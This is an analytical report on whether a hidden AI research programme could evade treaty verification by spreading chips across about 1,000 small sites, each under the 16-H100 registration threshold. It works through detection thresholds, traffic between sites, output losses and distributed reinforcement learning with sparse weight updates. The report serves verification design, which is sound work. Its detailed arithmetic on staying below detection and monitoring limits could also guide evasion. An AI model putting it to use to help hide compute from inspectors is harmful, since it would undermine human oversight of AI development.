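# Splitting AI research agents across many small sites: feasibility and detection

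## Research agents, treaty limits and the argument for small sites

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to halt or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of the proposals would restrict AI research as well as the building of new models. Governments would need a way to check one another's compliance, and most proposals rely on finding and monitoring the specialised chips on which AI systems run. A state or company that wanted to cheat would have to hide some of those chips. It might try to spread them across many sites, each too small to attract notice, and have AI systems there continue the forbidden research. Whether this could work depends on how much data the sites would have to exchange, how well their results could be combined, and what inspectors and intelligence services can find.

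### Inference, training and research agents

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the parameters by training, in which chips repeatedly run the model on examples, calculate how each parameter should change to improve the result, and apply the changes. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to keep combining their proposed changes (the gradients), which requires fast links between them. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The parameters no longer change, so two groups of chips can each run a copy of the model without exchanging anything, and the inputs and outputs are mostly text.

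Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, based a verification proposal on this difference. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, which could carry the text a model produces but not training gradients. Inspectors who had checked the cables could then be fairly sure that the group was not helping to train a large model elsewhere. The proposal concerns chips that their owner has declared. The same difference works against inspectors when chips are hidden, because a group that only runs inference can work over a modest connection.

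A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps. Given a question, such as whether a change to a training method saves computing time, the agent writes the code for a test, runs it, reads the output, picks the next thing to try and eventually reports what it found. An already trained model makes each of those choices through inference. The tests need computing power of their own, and in AI research a test often means training a small model. Scher (2026) lists the same two uses for a secret data centre, running experiments and running unmonitored inference, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, and considers such data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban.

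In June 2026 Scher described the leading AI companies as working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' work. He said people were still important to the process but expected the balance to shift substantially towards AI within several years. By the time an agreement came into force, he thinks, AI systems would probably do a large share of AI research and perhaps all of it. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and states can interview them, follow where they work and reward those who report violations. Agents are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, although intensive monitoring of them raises fewer legal and moral objections. Once agents can do the research unaided, a covert programme needs computing power but not experts, so verifiers would mainly have to search for chips.

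### Why verification proposals count chips

Progress in AI draws on computing power, data and algorithms. Only computing power takes up space and uses electricity, and its supply chain is very narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle follow every new AI chip from fabrication to installation. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because secret data centres may be hard to find and partly because advances in distributed training could let many data centres work together on one training run.

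Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too. They estimate that on the order of a million chips are still unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish which building it is in.

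Verifiers look for large clusters because training has needed them. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough proxy for the resulting model's capability, and developers train frontier models in very large data centres. But if a state watches only the large data centres, a cheater has a reason to distribute training over smaller ones, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges in its *Summary* of the 2024 report.

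### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by a team at MIRI, contains the full text of a proposed treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI capabilities from advancing, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. The draft is strict, and MIRI holds that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. No such agreement was in force in June 2026, when Scher was still writing about what would hold "if and when" one was. The drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist, and they call their numerical limits best guesses.

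The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval from on-site inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list, while smaller runs are free of oversight. The draft also bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit slightly below the state of the art of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of that period, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

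Because AI chips differ in speed, the draft measures their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. The draft's registration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. Any set of chips with a combined capacity above that is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must keep in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each government must hand over a register of its clusters that gives the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers.

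Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second (faster than ordinary internet connections outside data centres), or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum speed. A separate article allows smaller groups of chips to stay undeclared only as long as nobody networks them into a covered cluster or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. It also forbids governments to break up clusters to escape the rule. The drafters evidently foresaw compute structuring, the division of computing work into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold.

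Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 with training in mind. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Other proposals start much higher. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^17 operations per second and Anthony Aguirre from 10^18, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents.

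The draft is far less certain about inference. It says that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing model is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. It describes the problem as manageable as of August 2025 because the models of the day did not obviously seem capable enough for their output to matter much. It warns that monitoring will become harder, and might become impossible, the longer capabilities grow before an agreement takes effect. Scher examines the most direct remedy, automated classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs and flag forbidden research. Since inference needs relatively few chips, such classifiers would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster in the world.

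Separate articles of the draft restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. They also restrict distributed training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. To check compliance, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, all measures designed for research done by people. A group of agents on 16 chips could break the research articles without falling under the cluster rule.

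### One site or a thousand

A hypothetical developer has 16,000 H100-equivalents and wants to use them for forbidden research with agents. It can keep them all at one site (a single physical location where fast local links connect the chips) or spread them across 1,000 sites of 16 each. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost about $500 million either way. The electricity figures below are based on 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, in line with the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten give for 10,000. The training times extend the drafters' calculation on the assumption that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

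| | One site of 16,000 | 1,000 sites of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 16 megawatts | about 16 kilowatts per site |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP in training | about 17.5 hours | about two years for one site alone |
| Position under the cluster rule | covered | a site alone is not covered; sites that work together over a network are one cluster of 16,000 |

Splitting the chips therefore does not make the project legal; at most, it lowers the chance of the developer being found. Under the natural reading of the draft, sites that divide up the research and pass results to one another perform a workload together, so the whole collection is a covered cluster. The research ban would apply even if, as a lawyer might argue, agents that only exchange an occasional report are separate workloads.

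### The argument in four premises

The case for small sites as a threat to verification rests on four claims:

1. A model capable of useful research fits on a small site.
2. The sites need to exchange little data with one another.
3. Someone can pool their results at a bearable cost.
4. The chance of detection depends mainly on the size of a site.

If all four hold, monitoring every large data centre under an agreement could still miss a research programme of 16,000 H100-equivalents. If any one fails, the programme loses much of its output or becomes easier to find.

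The least contested claim is that a capable model fits on a small site. Scher notes that inference takes few chips and that smaller models run on consumer hardware. Whether a given model fits depends mostly on the chips' memory, which the draft's threshold ignores and a proposed memory limit is meant to cover. Small sites constrain experiments more than inference. Scher cites an analysis by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which a site with 16 H100-equivalents could perform in under a day at the speed the drafters assume. But practitioners report that many ideas do well in small tests and then fail at scale, and Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefit of several of the most consequential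 innovations depends on the size of the training run. A developer that splits 16,000 chips across 1,000 sites therefore has to guess which ideas will scale or find a way to train across sites, whereas with all the chips in one building it could run the larger tests.

The claim about data exchange follows from how inference works, at least for a model that fits on one site. Agents at different sites would trade text, code and figures. How much they would trade, and how that compares with the capacity of ordinary connections, has to be calculated and measured. The claim is weaker if a model is too large for one site and has to run across several, because its parts must then exchange intermediate results for every word they produce. Scher and colleagues also date their version of the claim, saying that the wide gap in bandwidth between training and inference holds for "the algorithms of 2025".

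Pooling can mean combining the agents' findings or training a better model on their output. A thousand groups of agents produce a thousand streams of findings, many of them duplicated or wrong, and a person or an agent has to sort them and redirect the work. The developer may also want to train a better model on what the agents have produced, either in one place or across the sites by low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. The developer may have to do this training where inspectors can see it. Scher expects violators with small secret clusters to want the large monitored ones for their final training runs, and proposes that inspectors review the code of every such run for methods that were unpublished before the agreement. That check would miss a developer who also trained in secret, but it would keep new methods out of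 the largest data centres.

There is some direct evidence that larger sites are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 chips and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view. They rely on a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records also become less useful for smaller sites, because fairly few buildings draw 10 megawatts, while 100 kilowatts is typical of millions of mid-size commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is hiding them, and much less so below that. They note that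 this figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think deliberate concealment could hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a developer with a single site has some chance of escaping detection too.

The draft requires registration above 16 H100-equivalents. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that the detection threshold (the smallest covert effort that a verification regime would find with a stated probability in a stated time) may be about 600 times higher for a search that relies on buildings' appearance and power use. On-site checks would not easily close this gap. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the United States and China agree to more. At that rate, with one site per inspection, inspectors would need 50 years to visit 1,000 suspected sites.

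The weak point in this reasoning is the word "mainly", because sales records, chip registries and informants do not depend on a building's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes large decentralised collections of chips among the things a regime must rule out, and lists whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work among the ways to do it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that how well whistleblowing works depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a small site needs few people and leaves few traces. But a thousand small sites still need people to buy, install and maintain their chips, and any of those people could become an informant.

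## Calculations and measurements of traffic between inference sites

The claim that scattered sites need only modest connections is about traffic between sites. Traffic inside a site is much heavier, and it limits how far apart the chips can be and therefore how small a useful site can be.

### Why one copy of a model occupies several chips

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about four characters in English. For every token, the chips running the model read its parameters from memory and calculate with them, layer by layer. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and the largest models need hundreds of gigabytes or more, so an operator has to divide each copy of such a model among several chips. Those chips must exchange intermediate results in every layer.

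Most of the largest open models are "mixture-of-experts" models. Each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts in each of 60 layers and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. When the experts are on different chips, every layer has to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and then collect the results. According to *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, a benchmark report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, one pass through the model involves about 120 of these exchanges.

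In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, calculates that communication over data-centre links takes about 242 microseconds per layer for its 61-layer model, or 14.76 milliseconds per token. This limits any one conversation to a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens a second. If the same communication ran between two cities with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the delay alone would add more than a second to every token. A site that runs a model of this kind at a useful speed therefore has to hold at least one complete copy.

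### The memory floor

A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1,000 GB. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, which leaves 280 GB for the working memory (key-value cache) of all the agents the site serves. This cache holds intermediate results for the text an agent has read and written so far, so the chips don't have to reprocess it all for each new token.

The number of agents that fit into 280 GB depends on the model's design. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, gives figures for an internal trillion-parameter model with a hybrid design, in which most layers use a small, fixed amount of working memory however long the text is. An agent needs 701 MiB for 32,000 tokens of text and 2,316 MiB for 128,000 tokens, so 280 GB would hold about 380 of the shorter contexts or 115 of the longer ones. The numbers would be somewhat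 lower in practice because the serving software also needs memory. In older designs, the working memory for a single long text can reach tens of gigabytes, so the same site might serve only a dozen agents.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that some of the best models needed around ten chips to run. The number has since fallen for models of a given size, because newer chips have more memory and operators store parameters at lower precision. SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K2.5 at four bits per parameter, which halves its size to about 500 GB, with a full copy on each group of four Nvidia B200 chips. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, fit the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on two GB300 chips, also at four bits per parameter (vLLM, 2026). Each of these chips is much faster than an H100, so the minimum has fallen less in H100-equivalents than in number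 of chips.

### Text and gradients

If the 16 H100s generate 10,000 tokens a second and each token takes 4 bytes as plain text, the output is about 0.32 megabits a second. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind another serving program, reports a similar generation rate. It describes tests of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s that compared large pools with independent groups of 16. A pool of 72 chips generated 22,282 tokens a second for every eight chips, 5.2 times the rate of the small groups. Each group of 16 therefore generated about 8,600 tokens a second, or 0.27 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would leave less working memory and might well run slower.

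Models process input faster than they generate output. The same tests imply that 16 H100s could process about 30,000 to 35,000 input tokens a second if they did nothing else, which is about 1 megabit a second. Newer hardware raises these totals, but the traffic stays small. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens a second per chip, so a full rack of 72 chips generating at that rate would send about 17 megabits a second. Most of this text doesn't need to leave the site, since an agent that tests its code there only has to send out its findings.

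Gradients are far larger. At two bytes per parameter, one uncompressed set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model is 2 TB, which would take about 44 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Conventional training exchanges gradients at every step, so 10,000 steps at that speed would take about 50 years.

| What crosses a link of 100 megabits a second | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
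| A context of 128,000 tokens, as text | 0.5 MB | 0.04 seconds |
| The same context, as the hybrid model's working memory | 2.4 GB | 3.2 minutes |
| All text that 16 H100s generate in a day | 3 GB | 4 minutes |
| The parameters of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 22 hours |
| One set of its gradients, at two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 44 hours |

The first two rows show why agents at different sites would exchange text rather than copies of the model's working memory. The hybrid model needs 7.4 seconds on eight H200 chips to process 128,000 tokens from scratch, so a site that receives the text can rebuild the working memory long before a copy would arrive.

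Scher and Thiergart made a similar comparison for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with groups of 128 H100s that each worked on a full copy. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so each group would have had to send gradients at 131 GB a second. The same group running the finished model would take in about 85 kB of text a second, 1.5 million times less. They extrapolated the 85 kB from a 16-chip test, and a larger group may process several times more per chip. To allow for better training methods, they assumed that a cheater could cut the gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB a second, which is still about 150 times the text traffic. They proposed capping declared groups at 1 megabit a second, which would slow even training with the reduced traffic about a hundredfold.

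A declared site could run research agents at full speed under such a cap, and a network operator would have little reason to suspect an undeclared site from its traffic volume.

### The interconnect-limit experiments

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the gap on real hardware. Aaron Scher, who had co-written the proposal, supervised the project. The team rented two machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud, connected by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each machine had two A100 chips (the generation before the H100) and ran a small program that counted the bytes crossing the link and recorded the total every 15 seconds.

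For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model across both machines. For inference, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions and also ran an image generator and a video generator. Training kept the link busy at 2 to 3 GB a second. Text inference averaged about 10 kB a second, roughly the data rate of a digital phone call. Image generation came closest to the training rate, peaking at about 700 kB a second at one image every two seconds. Video generation sent less data per second than image generation because each clip took so long to compute.

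Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a limit of 1 MB (8 megabits) a second would allow all three kinds of inference but stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a working scheme would need an exception for it. They also tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, synchronising the two machines only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronisation still caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second, which triggered their alarm.

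These results support the arithmetic for text, although the test was easy. The language model fitted on one machine, so the link carried only questions and answers. The load was also light, with one text summarisation request every two seconds and answers of about 500 words. Such answers amount to only 1 or 2 kB a second, so if the 10 kB average comes from the same load, prompts and network overhead made up most of it. Even with a tenfold overhead, the 16 H100s would need less than 3 megabits a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They say that either might stay under a limit.

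They did not measure any production system, but they cite public material on production networks by Patel and colleagues and by Si and colleagues as evidence for the same gap. They caution that inference at the leading companies may produce more traffic than their tests did. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a text-generation unit in DeepSeek's own service as 144 H800 chips in 18 machines, with each chip averaging 1,850 tokens a second. At 4 bytes a token, the whole unit's output is about 8.5 megabits a second. Traffic between the machines is far heavier because the model's experts are spread over all 18. A limit of 8 megabits a second between individual machines would therefore shut the service down, while the same limit around the whole unit would be only slightly too low.

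### What a small site loses in output

DeepSeek uses 144 chips because large pools get more work out of each chip, not because the model needs that much memory. To generate a token, a chip has to read the parameters it holds from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation. If the chip serves many requests at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them. A large pool can serve more requests at once because a single copy of the model takes up a smaller share of its memory. With a trillion parameters at one byte each, 16 H100s have 17.5 GB of working memory left per chip, whereas 128 H100s holding one copy have about 72 GB. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a report on 128 H200 chips, gives the same reason for spreading a model's experts widely.

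In the LMSYS tests with DeepSeek-V3, the loss was a factor of 5.2 for writing and up to 3.3 for reading, though not all of it is due to size. LMSYS attributes the gain in reading largely to faster calculation routines and better scheduling, some of which a small site could also adopt. It attributes the gain in writing mainly to serving four times as many requests at once, which does depend on the size of the pool. Other published rates for large pools are somewhat lower. DeepSeek's 1,850 tokens a second per chip and vLLM's 2,200 per H200 are about 3.5 and 4 times what each H100 in the groups of 16 produced, though the workloads differ.

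For Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis's best result on a rack of 72 linked chips was 12,587 tokens a second per chip, 3.1 times the 4,021 it measured on groups of four B200s. (These rates appear to count the tokens read as well as those written.) The comparison favours the rack, because SemiAnalysis used different serving software on it and tested the small groups with at most 64 simultaneous requests, but the rack with up to 4,096. When both handled 32 requests, the small groups did better, at 3,108 tokens a second per chip against 1,230. A rack only does better with hundreds or thousands of simultaneous requests. The rack's best result did not depend on spreading the experts over all its chips, since eight chips generating text, with others reading the input for them, did as well as 16.

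The gap widens when users want fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives the rack an advantage of up to 4.4 times at 125 tokens a second per user. The two systems in that test had more similar software. The data rate per chip drops by a factor of 18 once traffic leaves an eight-chip machine. At the low end, Nvidia reports a gain of up to 1.8 times from spreading experts more widely on the same type of rack, according to a summary on daily.dev. Nvidia sells the racks and has no reason to understate their advantage, but its test is the best measure of the effect of wide spreading alone because it holds the hardware constant.

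Small sites thus seem to lose roughly half to four-fifths of their potential output. The 16,000 H100-equivalents of the earlier example, split across 1,000 sites, would produce about as much text as a single pool of 3,000 to 9,000. To match a pool of 16,000, a developer would need between 29,000 and 83,000 chips at small sites. This would be ruinous for a commercial service, but for a covert programme it mainly means acquiring more chips without leaving a record. Even 83,000 is less than a tenth of the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

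Newer hardware makes up for much of this loss. vLLM ran DeepSeek-R1 on two GB300s, and each reached 3,072 tokens a second, slightly more than an H100 in LMSYS's large pool. Together, the two GB300s delivered around 70 per cent of the output of 16 H100s in a small group.

### Long contexts, larger models and files

Research agents work with far longer texts than these tests used. LMSYS gave the model inputs of 2,000 tokens and SemiAnalysis 1,000 to 8,000, while an agent that has spent hours on a codebase may have a context of 100,000 or more. A long context hardly affects the traffic between sites, since the working memory stays where it is and each step adds little new text. *ISER-MoE* (2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the system could reuse about 95 per cent of the working memory from earlier steps. Traffic grows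 only if the software that controls the agents runs somewhere else and sends the full text again at every step. With 115 agents at 128,000 tokens each and one step every 30 seconds, this would require about 16 megabits a second, which an ordinary connection can carry.

Long contexts reduce output instead. A site that could serve several hundred agents with short texts has room for only 115 with long ones, so each reading of the parameters serves fewer agents. Large pools have more memory to spare, so the gap between small and large pools is probably wider for research agents than in the benchmarks. But long texts also cause problems in large pools. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) notes that in DeepSeek's design, which it puts at 320 chips, long contexts overload the part of the model that looks back over the text and leave the experts underused. Its alternative puts the two parts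 on separate chips and is meant to run efficiently with fewer chips. None of the size comparisons above used contexts as long as an agent's, so the actual loss is unknown.

Larger models are a more serious problem for small sites. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 1,600 GB, which is more than the 1,280 GB on 16 H100s. At half a byte it needs 800 GB and leaves 480 GB free. Even when the model fits, spare memory makes a large difference to output. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, chips with 288 GB each served the model up to 2.83 times as fast as chips with 192 GB. SemiAnalysis also reports that Hopper chips, the H100's generation, struggle "to serve K3 at all", referring to a newer model in the Kimi series. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a commercial-grade service for the open model GLM-5.2 on 24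 B300 chips, which is more than an operator strictly needs but still a small installation. For now, a capable open model fits on a small site, but a site of 16 H100s is close to its limit and could not hold the next generation without heavy compression.

Files are harder to generalise about. Code, papers and experiment logs are mostly text and can be sent quickly. The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model that an agent has trained as a test take up 16 GB, which takes about 21 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. A 1 TB dataset takes 22 hours at that speed, which is acceptable if the site needs it once but not if agents fetch new data every day. Sending that dataset to 1,000 sites from a single source would take more than nine days on a 10-gigabit-a-second connection, because the total is 1,000 TB. A programme that relies on large image or video collections would therefore generate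 much more traffic than one that works on text, and most of it would come from the source. The experiments also use some of the site's chips, which leaves fewer for the agents.

### Splitting one copy across sites

The low traffic figures do not apply when a model is too large for a single site. Each copy must then be split across several sites, and ordinary connections between them cannot support this at a useful speed.

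Splitting a model between sites requires the least communication when each site holds a block of consecutive layers, because a token's data then crosses between sites once per block instead of at every layer. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports that this arrangement produced 2.8 tokens a second with untrained models on three machines connected over the public internet. Toth and Oprisa were promoting their own system and included this arrangement as a baseline, so they had little incentive to optimise it. Handling many requests at once would raise the total, but the amount of data sent between sites would then become the limit. Between layers, a model such as Llama 3.1 405B represents each token by 16,384 numbers, which take up about 32 kB, compared with a few bytes for the token as text. At 8,600 tokens a second, each link between sites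 would have to carry over 2 gigabits a second.

Toth and Oprisa's own system refines a whole passage in one trip through the machines instead of sending one token at a time. It reached 335 tokens a second with 10 billion parameters, but only 24 with 51 billion. The parameters were again random, so the output was not meaningful text. The delay between sites would matter much less if models of this kind matched conventional ones in quality, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

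*Prefill-as-a-Service* examines a different split, in which one site reads the input and another writes the output. Each site has a complete copy of the model, but the reading site must send its working memory to the writing site. For MiniMax-M2.5, a model of the older design with 229 billion parameters, a single group of eight H200 chips produces working memory at about 60 gigabits a second. The trillion-parameter hybrid produces about 3 gigabits a second. In the paper's case study, 32 H200s read long inputs and send the working memory to a second cluster. This requires 13 gigabits a second on average, a figure calculated from measured speeds, not observed in live operation. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calls this modest, which it is between commercial data centres, but it is 130 times the capacity of a 100-megabit connection and nearly 50,000 times the text output of 16 H100s.

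Inspectors could look for traffic on this scale, since few small premises have a constant flow of several gigabits a second between them. The older design's 60 gigabits a second would also exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 25 between machines. The hybrid's 13 gigabits would not, so the cluster rule would cover the hybrid only through the clause on shared workloads.

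## Experiments on gathering scattered results for training

A site that holds a complete copy of a model can work for weeks and send out nothing but text. The developer gains from a thousand such sites only if someone gathers what they produce, and the cost of gathering depends on what they send back. It could be any of three things:

- findings and code, which a person or another agent reads while the model itself stays as it is
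- rollouts, each the record of one attempt by the model at a task, which a trainer can use to improve the model by reinforcement learning
- gradient updates, the changes that each site has made to its own copy of the model by training it

Findings and rollouts are both mostly text and take up little space. Using rollouts requires more data transfer than using findings, because the improved model has to be sent back to the sites.

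### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and then makes its more successful attempts more likely in future. Across many sites, it runs as a loop:

1. Each site runs the current model on a set of tasks and lets it make several attempts at each.
2. A program scores the attempts. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task it runs tests on the code.
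3. The sites send the scored rollouts to a trainer, a group of chips that adjusts the model's parameters (also called its weights).
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the sites, and the loop starts again.

In GRPO, the most common method for training models to reason, the trainer scores a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

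Sending model weights to the sites requires moving far more data than collecting their results. In the example of 1,000 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each, every site generates about 0.32 megabits of text a second. If the sites sent all of it to the trainer, the trainer would receive 320 megabits a second, or about 3.5 TB a day, which a single gigabit connection could carry. Sending the trillion-parameter model's full 1 TB of weights to one site would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. Sending them to all 1,000 sites would mean moving 1,000 TB, nearly 300 times what the sites send back in a day.

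### Smaller updates

Most of that traffic is unnecessary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compared the weights of five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, before and after each step of reinforcement learning. About 99 per cent of the weights had not changed, although the training method had computed changes for nearly all of them.

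This happens because the trainer stores each weight at 32 bits, while the copies that do the work use a 16-bit format, which cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's value. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in very small steps, since larger ones make it unstable, so most changes are lost when the weights are rounded to 16 bits. They accumulate in the trainer's 32-bit copy until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. A trainer can therefore send only the 16-bit values that have changed, along with their positions, and each site can rebuild the new model exactly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced an update from 14 GB to 140 MB.

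In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report almost the same figures, with more than 99 per cent of weights often unchanged and traffic reduced by a factor of about 100. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found slightly more change in some models, including one with 72 billion parameters in which 1.85 per cent of the weights changed. If the proportion stays near 1 per cent at a trillion parameters, an update would shrink to about 10 GB and reach a site in 13 minutes. At 2 per cent it would take about twice as long. Both figures are extrapolations to a much larger model and to weights of one byte instead of two. Miahi and Belilovsky expect coarser formats to hide more of the changes, but their main experiments all used the 16-bit format.

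### Stale weights

A site can keep working with its old weights while new ones are on their way, though the trainer then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated model. To test how much this matters, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts up to four training steps old. Its scores rose just as they did without any delay.

A thousand sites would easily exceed four steps. If each site serves 115 agents, as in the earlier calculation for long texts, and generates 10,000 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 19 minutes. The sites together complete 115,000 attempts in that time. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 attempts for each round of training. At that size, each version of the model would produce enough attempts for 28 rounds before the next version could replace it. If each site had to wait 22 hours for a full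 set of weights, each version would produce enough for nearly 2,000 rounds.

The trainer could use more attempts per round, but returns usually diminish as rounds get larger. Small updates thus reduce the delay from one that is too long to work to one that no one has tested. Slow tasks would help, since an agent that waits hours for an experiment produces fewer attempts per update. For quick tasks, much of what 1,000 sites produce would be surplus, and a developer might do nearly as well with fewer sites.

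### Published reinforcement-learning runs

In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, from the existing model QwQ-32B. Volunteers ran the model on their own hardware and sent its attempts at problems, called rollouts, to a central cluster that did the training. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Relay servers sent the volunteers each new 62 GB set of weights, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits a second. The volunteers together would send back about 0.5 GB of text for 4,096 rollouts, if each ran to the maximum length of 32,000 tokens.

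The trainer rarely had to wait. Each round took it 21 to 22 minutes, and enough checked rollouts for the next round arrived within 22 to 29 minutes of each broadcast. Jaghouar and colleagues estimate that the volunteers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer. This was partly because the researchers discarded every task on which all attempts had the same score and kept sampling until they had a full batch. They also had to check that volunteers had run the right model, which a developer that owns all its sites could skip.

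The run provides better evidence about logistics than about quality. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, against 76.6 for QwQ-32B, the model it started from. On the 2025 test it scored 64.9 against 64.8, and it did slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, but they did not train the same model in one place for comparison. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites later benchmarking by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the scattered hardware or a general weakness of reinforcement learning caused the apparent drop.

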